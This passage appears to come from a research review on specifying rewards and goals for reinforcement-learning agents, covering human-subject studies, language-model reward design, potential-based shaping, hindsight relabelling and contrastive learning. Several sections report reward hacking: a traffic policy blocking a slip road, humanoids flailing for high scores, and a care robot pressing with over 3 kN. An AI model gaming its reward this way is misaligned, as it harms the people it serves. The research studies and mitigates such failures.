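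These experiments compare reward shapes for one fixed goal, the upright position of the pendulum, so the same comparison would apply to an agent with no goal input. Unlike the quadratic reward, the goal-oriented reward gives little guidance far from the goal. At a distance of 4 it is about 0.0003, so a small improvement there barely changes the score. Lawrence and Mesbah note that the planning horizon must be long enough for the agent to "see" the goal. An agent that never gets close to the goal has the same problem as one with sparse rewards.

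Some dense rewards do not distort the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999, cited by Abel and colleagues) identified a class of extra rewards that can guide learning without changing the optimal policy. In *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, Valieva and Banerjee (2024) give a condition under which dense rewards in goal-conditioned learning preserve the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. They prove that a dense reward that meets this condition can reduce the experience an agent needs and never increases it. In their tests on 12 standard control tasks, agents trained with such rewards did better than agents trained with sparse ones.

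## Studies of people and programs writing rewards and goals

Even when a suitable reward or goal provably exists, people may not manage to write it. Rani and colleagues followed their formal results with an experiment to test this. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen wrote goals and rewards for simulated robots, and the other fifteen predicted what the robot would do from finished goals and rewards.

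### Writing an objective from a video

The experiment used three small tasks. In one, a robot carried a suitcase across a workspace. In another, a robot arm stacked blocks. In the third, a self-driving car picked up a passenger, dropped them off and kept its battery charged. Each task had four or five actions and six or seven conditions that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase".

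The writers watched a video of the robot at work and wrote an objective meant to produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they listed the facts the robot should achieve. For a reward, they entered scores in a table that paired every fact with every action. For example, they could give the robot 50 points for exiting the task while holding the suitcase. Each person wrote a goal and a reward for each of the three tasks, for a total of 45 goals and 45 rewards.

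Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier. Instead, only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards. They then ran two follow-ups, with new videos in one and a simpler kind of reward in the other:

| Version of the experiment | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, three tasks | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos that show when a fact stops being true | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
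| Suitcase task only, with points for facts and not for actions | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

### Facts that are true only midway

A goal describes only how a task ends, and the most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that is true only partway through. In the suitcase video, the robot picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down. Many people described these steps in their goal, listing "the robot is holding the suitcase" along with the suitcase's final location. No plan achieves that goal, because the robot can't still be holding the suitcase once it has put it down.

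Most goals were correct with the new videos, which marked each fact that became false. This suggests that people had largely misunderstood what "facts to be achieved" meant, and that a better interface can fix this. A shared misunderstanding would also explain how five people wrote 15 wrong goals between them.

Including a fact from midway through the task does less harm in a reward than in a goal. A reward can give points for moving while holding the suitcase and more points for finishing, so the best policy may still be the one in the video. But this kind of reward often goes wrong when agents get stuck in loops, which Rani and colleagues note could not happen in their tasks. Suppose a robot arm gets 1 point each time it picks up a block and 10 points for ending the task with the block in the bin, five steps after the first pick-up. With $\gamma = 0.98$, doing the task properly has a return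 of $1 + 10 \times 0.98^5 \approx 10$. Picking the block up every two steps and dropping it again forever has a return of $1/(1 - 0.98^2) \approx 25$. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites many recorded cases where designers rewarded both the goal and a step towards it, and got behaviour they didn't intend.

People's habit of listing the steps of a task makes goals impossible to achieve and rewards exploitable. An impossible goal is easier to catch than an exploitable reward, because a planner will report that it found no plan.

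### How the scoring affects the comparison

The study also scored goals and rewards differently. Rani and colleagues compared each goal with a list of the right facts. For each reward, they computed the best policy with value iteration, a standard algorithm for small problems, and checked whether the robot would behave as it did in the video. Many different rewards could pass that test, but few goals could match the list. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for programs that turn text into planning problems, illustrates the difficulty with a goal that has many correct formal versions. A fairer experiment would have given each participant's goal to a planner and compared the resulting behaviour.

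A planner probably wouldn't have fixed most of the wrong goals, though. According to the paper's text, 75% of them contained incorrect facts, and missing facts seem to account for only one of the 37. The paper's table contradicts this by labelling all 37 as incomplete. Four of the 21 correct reward answers allowed other behaviours that were just as good as the one in the video. Without those four, 17 of 45 reward answers (38%) would be correct, still about twice the figure for goals.

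The follow-ups are too small to show a difference between the two forms. With the new videos, 73% and 67% differ by a single answer. Rani and colleagues conclude from the version without actions that tying points to actions had helped people write rewards. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results, because rewards were correct more often without actions (67%) than with them (47%). The follow-up also used only one of the three tasks.

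### Saying too little and saying too much

The four rewards that also allowed other behaviours were underspecified in Rani and colleagues' sense. Their paper also uses the term, more loosely, for goals that leave out part of the list. These are different faults. If the arm should stack three blocks but the goal includes only the top two, the shortest plan stops early and the result is wrong every time. If two routes earn the same reward, the robot may take the right one during testing and the wrong one later.

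The researchers predicted that people would include too little in their objectives more often than too much, but found the opposite. Of the correct answers in the original experiment, 6 goals and 16 rewards were overspecified, meaning that a smaller objective would have produced the same behaviour. In the follow-ups, every correct answer was overspecified. The paper measures size by counting the facts in a goal and the non-zero scores in a reward. A goal had six or seven facts to choose from, while the reward table had roughly 24 to 35 cells, so part of the difference between goals and rewards comes from the interface.

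An extra fact in an objective makes no difference in the situation shown in the video, but it can matter when someone reuses the objective elsewhere. Suppose a goal for the suitcase task also includes "the robot is by the north wall" because the video ended there. A robot that delivers to the other side of the building will then walk back to the north wall afterwards.

### Effort, confidence and prediction

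People found goals much easier to write than rewards. On average, they took 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward. They rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and 13 of the 15 participants said goals were easier to specify. The statistical tests treat the 45 answers as independent although they came from 15 people, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. However, the preference for goals is large and also appeared in the follow-ups.

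Participants also rated their own performance higher with goals than with rewards (14.2 against 10.2), even though 37 of their 45 goals were wrong and they made mistakes less often with rewards. Feeling more successful with the form they got wrong more often would make it harder for them to notice their failures.

The other fifteen participants saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly 42 times out of 45 for goals (93%) and 41 out of 45 for rewards (91%). Time and mental demand were also similar, although most people again said they preferred goals. With only three options and a handful of facts, the task was too easy to reveal much of a difference. Still, the results don't support the common assumption that people read goals more accurately than tables of rewards.

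### Experts tuning rewards by trial and error

Experience with reinforcement learning doesn't prevent these errors. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people trained in the field, more than half of them doctoral students, as each spent an hour designing a reward.

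The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

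In Booth and colleagues' study, a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to help the agent. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each final reward and found that 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 47% also worked when the food and water were in opposite corners.

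The main cause was a habit of ranking situations by how good they seem. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being hungry is better than being thirsty. The resulting reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does so is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 on most steps. If it instead goes for food nine steps away, it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and if it does, it loses 1 point on each step back to the water. By a rough calculation, an agent that keeps making these trips averages slightly less than zero per step. The ranking of the four situations is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and only 30% of participants mentioned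 how rewards add up.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means choosing a reward that suits one learning algorithm or setting but works badly with others. They took every reward that participants had tried and trained new agents on it with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In an extreme case, an agent was fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps with the rejected reward and about 1,000 with the chosen one. Because the test replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings, it shows that their choices transferred badly, but not that those choices were good for the original set-ups.

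A larger experiment without people found the same sensitivity to training choices. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. This result mixes two effects, because changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy as well as the difficulty of learning it. Changing only the algorithm leaves the optimal policy the same, and the correlations between algorithms for 107 of the participants' rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

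All of this evidence comes from one toy task, and Booth and colleagues didn't test goals. Their result suggests that the danger lies in adjusting a reward to make learning faster. The participants knew what they wanted and could have written it in one line, but they introduced errors when they made such adjustments. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one to define the task and one to aid training, which the designer can change freely. A goal's success test can serve as the fixed definition of the task, provided nobody tunes the test as well.

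### Checking a reward before training on it

Training an agent is a slow way to discover that a reward is wrong. A faster check is to collect pairs of recorded attempts, ask an expert which attempt in each pair is better, and calculate an alignment score that measures how well the reward's rankings match the expert's. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without this score and 93% of the time with it. Without the score, 55% of them did no better than chance.

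Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the alignment score and in 20% when they had not. The group without the score had only five people, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points. That can happen only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

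Participants also made only slightly fewer adjustments to the weights with the score (44 on average) than without it (50), although those who had it reported a lower workload. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that it would be better for a program to learn the weights from the expert's comparisons.

### Language models that write goals

Programs can also write the whole objective. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six language models on translating 90 plain-English requests into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A PDDL goal is a set of facts, sometimes with numerical conditions. The requests came from employees of the company where the researchers work, and most of these employees had no experience with PDDL. Half of the requests had no correct translation, for example because the problem description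 lacked the necessary facts or objects.

The six models, all from 2025, answered 92% to 96% of the requests correctly. Current models may well do better. These figures aren't comparable with the 18% for Rani and colleagues' participants, because the participants had to work out the goal from a video, while the models received it in words along with a formal description of the domain.

The most common error was writing a goal for a request that the language couldn't express. The six models did this 18 times in total, and rejected a request they could have translated 9 times. The error was more frequent before Balyo and colleagues added to the prompt a list of reasons why a request might be inexpressible. This mistake is hard to notice afterwards. If someone asks a robot to put a block in the bin gently, and the domain has no fact about force, a model might write {in(block, bin)}. The planner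 will find a plan, the robot will carry it out, and the success test will pass.

### Language models that write rewards

A reward needs more than translation, because its quality depends on what an agent learns from it. Most systems for automated reward design therefore use a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
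2. The system checks each program for errors.
3. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
4. The system scores the policies, either with the benchmark's own measure of success or by showing frames of the behaviour to a model that can interpret images.
5. The language model receives the results and revises the best reward, and the loop starts again.

Automated searches use the same trial and error as the experts Booth and colleagues studied, but they typically try 40 rewards, while each expert tried about four. The results can vary widely from one reward to the next. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of a method called Eureka, in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never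 succeeded. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that in some cases only two of eight ordinary rewards written by a language model led to policies that could complete a kitchen task.

Researchers have proposed many refinements to the loop, usually testing each one with their own code and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts these methods in a common framework, and compares six of them on robot-control tasks from four suites. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and combines the better ones, performed best in three of the four. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

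The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training

Even if none of the 30 had any real effect, about one would probably look helpful by chance at the usual 95% level, so the evidence for each of the four is moderate. But a new method that added a few simple choices to an existing one did better than all six published methods when the researchers let it rank rewards by the benchmark's own signal.

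Revising the rewards didn't bring them closer to the ones the benchmarks' designers had written by hand. For four methods, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the hand-written one. On the robot-arm tasks, this distance rose slightly over five rounds and had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed. Different rewards can lead to equally successful policies, so this is no objection to the method. But anyone who wants to know what the search has produced has to look at the behaviour as well as the code.

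### High scores for behaviour nobody wanted

For that reason, the BIRD researchers also rated videos of the trained policies. Of 67 clips of simulated humanoids walking or crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reward that the benchmark's designers had written. The raters judged all nine unnatural because the robots flailed their limbs to move forward. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned a similar reward.

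The most worrying example was a care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

Both raters were authors of the paper and knew what the study was for, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less closely on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). They did agree about the humanoids, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. So the nine high-scoring policies were no stranger than the others, and the reward had simply failed to favour natural movement. Across all the tasks, the raters gave 75 clips a high completion score and found 11 of those (15%) unnatural.

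Two ratings by outsiders would be useful, but the force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. That force also exposes a weakness of judging policies from video, which doesn't show contact force. Human ratings of completion matched the benchmark's scores well for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for the care robot (0.36). The language model that judged frames for some of the methods made its largest errors on the highest-scoring policies, where accurate ranking matters most.

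A goal such as {scratched(itch)} would also leave out the force, so none of this favours goals over rewards. The benchmark's reward for the care robot did include terms for contact force, but they evidently weren't strong enough. *ROOT* (2026) tries to improve the search by combining visual feedback with a record of earlier successes and failures. Survey respondents thought its robots matched the requested behaviour better than those of competing methods. Its evidence so far is mostly about movement, and the paper leaves object handling to future work.

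### Repairing a reward from preferences

If a reward turns out to be wrong, the designer can keep it and learn a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this by adding a neural network $g$ to the original reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{original}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy, which can be an existing, mediocre one. A person says which attempt in each pair is better, the network learns from the answers, and the process repeats.

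Suppose the original reward gives 10 points to a robot arm that throws a block into the bin and 8 to one that carries it. The user prefers carrying. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that someone picks the carried block is $\sigma(8 - 10) = 0.12$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The network could fix this by adding 3 points for carrying or by subtracting 3 for throwing, and either way the probability becomes $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the network favour subtraction, on the view that faulty rewards usually pay too much for something bad. They train it to minimise

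$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{agree}} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]}_{\text{disagree}}$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction for an attempt $\tau$ and the bars denote averages. The first term makes the repaired reward fit the person's answers. The second discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and discourages raising the score of the better attempt, which leaves lowering the score of the worse one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so the network can still make other corrections if the answers require them.

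They tested the method on four tasks with known faults in the reward. In the traffic task, for example, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained policy made self-driving cars block a motorway's slip road so that no other vehicles could join and slow the traffic. With the number of comparisons they allowed, the repaired rewards produced policies at least as good as those from every competing method, including methods that learn a reward from preferences alone. All the policies trained on repaired rewards also did better than the reference policy.

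However, the researchers simulated all the answers from each task's true reward, with some random errors, because collecting enough answers from experts would have cost too much. People may be less consistent, and the complete attempts in these tasks can run to thousands of steps. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answered ten questions about each of two versions of a coffee task. The system chose each question based on the earlier answers, to clarify something the original reward had left underspecified.

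Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on their repaired rewards for longer than the repair process had. The policies stayed as good or improved in the traffic task and a pandemic-control task, but they eventually got worse in a task where the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient.

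## Training experiments where success is rare

A correct reward or goal is of little use to an agent that never succeeds during training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a toy task, bit flipping, that shows how easily this happens. The state is a row of $n$ bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent has $n$ steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row, and it receives −1 at every step until it matches the target.

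Anyone who understands the task would flip the bits that differ from the target. An untrained agent has to find the target by accident among the $2^n$ possible rows of $n$ bits, and it sees at most $n+1$ of them in an episode. Its chance of success in an episode is therefore at most 1 in 585 with 13 bits, and 1 in 27 billion with 40.

Until the first success, every attempt has the same return. A standard learner favours actions that led to higher returns, so it has no basis for preferring one action over another. A single success doesn't solve the problem, because the learner still has to determine which actions contributed to it, which is called credit assignment. In Q-learning, the success first changes the value estimate for the final action, and only later updates change the estimates for earlier actions.

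Andrychowicz and colleagues found that DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, could solve the task with up to 13 bits. They argue that rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states wouldn't help much, because there are too many states to visit. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) tested a different kind of learner on almost the same task. With 8 bits, this learner did well without hindsight relabelling, but relabelling became important with 16.

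### Potential-based shaping

Bit flipping becomes easy if the reward is minus the number of wrong bits, because every correct flip then pays off immediately. The trouble with dense rewards is that they can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this side effect. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state looks, and adds the following bonus to the reward at every step:

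$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost all of the bonuses cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the episode never ends, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

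Suppose a gripper starts 2 units from a block, the potential is minus the distance, and $\gamma = 0.98$. Moving one unit closer gives a bonus of 1.02, and moving back gives a penalty of 0.96. The discounted total is 2 whether the gripper goes straight to the block, rocks back and forth forever, or never moves. Because the total is the same in each case, which behaviour is best depends only on the task's own reward.

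Other bonuses lack this protection and can reward an agent for repeating a loop, as with the arm that got more reward from picking up and dropping a block forever than from finishing its task. Ng and colleagues traced several known faults of this kind to bonuses that aren't differences of potentials. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only bonuses that are differences of potentials are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

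*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this to rewards written by language models. These rewards usually don't have the required form. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. A bonus at every step can give the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

Even experts can find it difficult to get the form right. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method meant to convert any bonus into a potential-based one. Other researchers later proved that it preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of an episode, so later actions may not be optimal. A cruder solution is to shrink the bonus to zero during training.

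Even a correct potential guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. The agent still has to find that policy, and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains how the bonus can make this harder. The paper studies PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from individual rewards and short sums of them, in which the bonuses don't fully cancel. In the gripper example, the agent receives 0.04 per step for standing still at a distance of 2 and 0.4 per step at a distance of 20, so the reward for inactivity is largest when the agent is furthest from the goal.

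The paper also considers a grid with lava that ends the episode. The potential drops to zero when the agent steps into the lava, which gives it the reward for the whole remaining distance at once. Over the full episode, this reward is no better than the bonus for reaching the goal, and the lava is never the best choice. But the paper predicts that shaping will cause more deaths early in training, when the policy is still nearly random.

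Adding a constant $c$ to the potential can discourage the agent from standing still, because it lowers the bonus for every step that doesn't end the episode by $(1-\gamma)c$. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a suitable shift from the task's rewards and the learner's initial value estimates. The initial estimates matter because, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without bonuses that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the values, so a poor potential slows learning even though it doesn't change the best policy.

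### Hindsight relabelling

Shaping requires someone to know roughly which states are promising. Hindsight relabelling instead gets more out of the failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to a hockey player who misses the net on the right and realises that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method, usually called HER, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a goal $g$, and the program stores every step with that goal and its reward.
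2. The program picks one or more goals that the agent did reach, such as the final state of the attempt.
3. It stores the same steps again with each new goal and recomputes the rewards.
4. The learner trains on a mixture of the original and relabelled steps.

For example, suppose the agent starts at 0000 and has to reach 1111, but ends at 1001 after four steps that each earn −1. If the program replaces the goal with 1001, the last step earns 0, and the learner has an example of success. After many such examples with different goals, a network can learn to flip whichever bits differ from the goal, and that rule also works for 1111.

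The new examples are valid because an action has the same result whichever goal the agent is pursuing. Kaelbling's algorithm could update its estimates for every goal at once for the same reason. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that a different policy chose, which Q-learning can do. Someone also has to supply a success test that works for any goal.

With HER, DQN solved bit flipping with up to 50 bits. In the 2017 paper, the researchers then tested HER on a simulated Fetch arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. Without HER, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly. To make lifting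 learnable, the researchers started half of its training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but they later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

They also moved the lifting policy to a physical robot. It succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after retraining with random errors added to its observations.

Dense rewards did surprisingly badly in the same experiments. The researchers tried several simple rewards based on the box's distance from the target, with and without HER, and none solved any of the tasks. One was the reduction in distance at each step, which is nearly a difference of potentials. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all, presumably because it was penalized when its clumsy early pushes moved the box the wrong way, as they often did. The researchers note that successful dense rewards for robot arms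 are usually more complicated than theirs, so the result counts only against simple distance rewards.

The agent performed best when the replacement goals were four or eight states that it reached later in the same attempt. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the data still had its original goal. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off from adding relabelling to AlphaZero, which plans by searching ahead. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled examples, and its training became unstable with too many.

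### When success depends on luck

Relabelling treats whatever outcome the agent reached as if it had been the goal. This can mislead the agent when the same action doesn't always have the same result.

Suppose action A reaches a goal 90% of the time and action B reaches it 30% of the time, and the agent has tried each equally often. One simple approach, goal-conditioned supervised learning, trains the policy to copy the actions that led to each goal. Out of 100 attempts with each action, A supplies 90 successes and B supplies 30, so the share of A among the successes is

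$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.3} = 0.75$$

The policy therefore chooses A 75% of the time, and its success rate is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. Always choosing A would succeed 90% of the time. The copied data contains B's successes but not its failures.

If this is the agent's only goal, it can fix the problem by collecting new attempts and copying the successes again. The ratio of A to B triples each time, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1.

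With several goals, repeating the training can lower the success rate. Suppose A reaches the first goal 90% of the time and a second goal 10% of the time, while B reaches the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. People ask for each goal equally often, and after each round the agent learns to copy its latest attempts, each relabelled with the goal it reached. When someone asks for the first goal, the agent chooses A 75% of the time after one round, 70% after two and 67% after three. This eventually settles at 60%, which gives a success rate of 66%. The agent chooses A less often because it mostly uses B when someone asks for the second goal, and the 30% of those B attempts that reach the first goal by accident are relabelled as examples of how to reach it.

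HER is less biased in this way because it also keeps each attempt under its original goal, so failures are still counted. But the relabelled copies add only successes. If the agent tries each action 100 times for the first goal, and the program adds one copy of each attempt with its outcome as the goal, A appears to succeed in 180 of 190 cases (95%) and B in 60 of 130 (46%). Both figures are too high, although A still has the higher rate.

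*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* describes another weakness of copying, one that doesn't depend on luck. An agent that wanders off course treats its wandering as a good way of reaching wherever it ended up, which reinforces its early habits. In the paper's method, the agent still copies its actions for the place it reached, but it also marks them down for the original goal if it ended up far from that goal. A network estimates this distance by learning which states tend to occur close together in time. The method matched or beat the leading copying and HER-based methods across the paper's tasks.

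### Contrastive reinforcement learning

A learner can avoid the mistake in the two-action example by comparing how often each action leads to the goal, instead of how often it appears among the successes. Contrastive reinforcement learning does this without a reward function or a distance tolerance. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

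The method trains a network called the critic to tell real futures from unrelated ones. It takes a state $s$ and action $a$ from a recorded attempt and pairs them with a state $s_f^+$ from later in the same attempt. The delay is random, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it averages about 100 steps. The method also takes a state $s_f^-$ from the future of some other, randomly chosen step. The critic turns the state and action into one list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the possible future state into another, $\psi(s_f)$. Its score is their inner product:

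$$f(s,a,s_f) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$$

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^+)\big) + \log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s_f^-))\big)\Big]$$

which gives real futures high scores and unrelated states low ones. As in the preference model for repairing rewards, $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Eysenbach and colleagues use a known result to show that the best possible critic is

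$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the discounted probability of being at $g$ in the future after taking action $a$. It is also the expected return for a reward that depends only on reaching $g$. The denominator measures how common $g$ is in the data. It is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for the goal it receives.

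In the two-action example, the goal occurs in 60% of all attempts, so A scores $\log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$ and B scores $\log(0.3/0.6) = -0.69$. The policy learns to always choose A and succeeds 90% of the time.

In longer tasks, a subtler bias remains, because the probability of reaching $g$ also depends on what the agent does after action $a$, and in the recorded attempts it was often pursuing a different goal. The critic therefore estimates the chance of reaching $g$ if the agent then behaves as it did on average in past attempts, which may be lower than if it pursued $g$ from then on. To prove that the method improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard attempts that would have been much more or less likely under the new goal than under the original one. In their experiments this filter could make results worse, so they left it out.

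The unfiltered method still did well. In the hardest robot task, where an arm had to move an object from one bin to another, it was the only method to succeed when given exact measurements. When given camera images, it succeeded less than half the time, but the competing methods, including HER, made no progress. However, a method that modelled future states directly was better at steering a four-legged robot through a maze, probably because that goal was only a pair of coordinates.

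### A single distant goal

These experiments gave agents goals of varying difficulty. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, asked what would happen if an agent attempted only the hardest one. They expected the idea to fail because the critic's scores for that goal should be meaningless until the agent has reached it, and nothing in the algorithm explicitly rewards exploration.

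They tested the agent on three tasks with a simulated Sawyer robot arm and on a spiral maze. In each, the agent received one example of the goal state, such as a peg in its hole, and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They first ran a random policy to see how often it would succeed by luck. It never succeeded in 75 million steps on each robot task and 40 million in the maze.

| Task | Random policy | Contrastive agent's first success (average) |
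| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a lid on a box | 0 of 600,000 attempts | attempt 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 of 600,000 attempts | attempt 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 0 of 600,000 attempts | attempt 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 0 of 400,000 attempts | attempt 11,724 |

Random actions produced no successes in 600,000 attempts, so their success rate is very probably below 1 in 200,000. The agent must have been exploring much more usefully than at random. Recordings from before the first success show that the arm first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over. As it became more successful, it visited fewer new positions.

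The critic in this experiment uses a multiple-choice version of the contrastive loss. For each state and action it has to pick the real future out of $N$ candidates:

$$\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,s_f^{(1)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(s,a,s_f^{(j)})}}$$

The real future is $s_f^{(1)}$, and a small penalty stops the scores from growing too large. The agent pursues one fixed goal while collecting data, but the policy still trains on many goals, taken from states in the agent's past attempts. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on only the fixed goal, it did worse, so its success didn't come from specialising in one goal.

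An agent that practised on a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people also did worse on all four tasks. In the 2017 HER experiments, by contrast, agents learned faster with varied goals even if only one mattered. The learning algorithm probably explains much of the difference. When Liu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reward-based algorithm, on a single goal with a sparse reward and HER, it rarely reached the goal.

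#### The dense-reward baseline

Another baseline was SAC with a dense reward. The robot tasks used the rewards from Meta-World, the benchmark they come from, and the maze used distance to the goal. This agent hardly ever succeeded either, although its reward rose during training.

Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods solved these tasks with dense rewards. Their comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the form of the objective, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to each. The safest conclusion is that contrastive learning with one example of the goal can beat a standard algorithm with a hand-written reward, on tasks where that reward was supposed to help.

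#### The critic, an impossible goal and moved objects

The structure of the critic was essential. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists of numbers with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together and produced a score, exploration with a single goal no longer worked. Both versions used smaller training batches in this test because the single network needed too much memory with larger ones.

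In one experiment, an agent in a maze had a goal it could not reach. The agent seemed to head towards it and got stuck, leaving many parts of the maze unexplored. Giving an agent an arbitrary distant goal therefore does not reliably make it explore everything.

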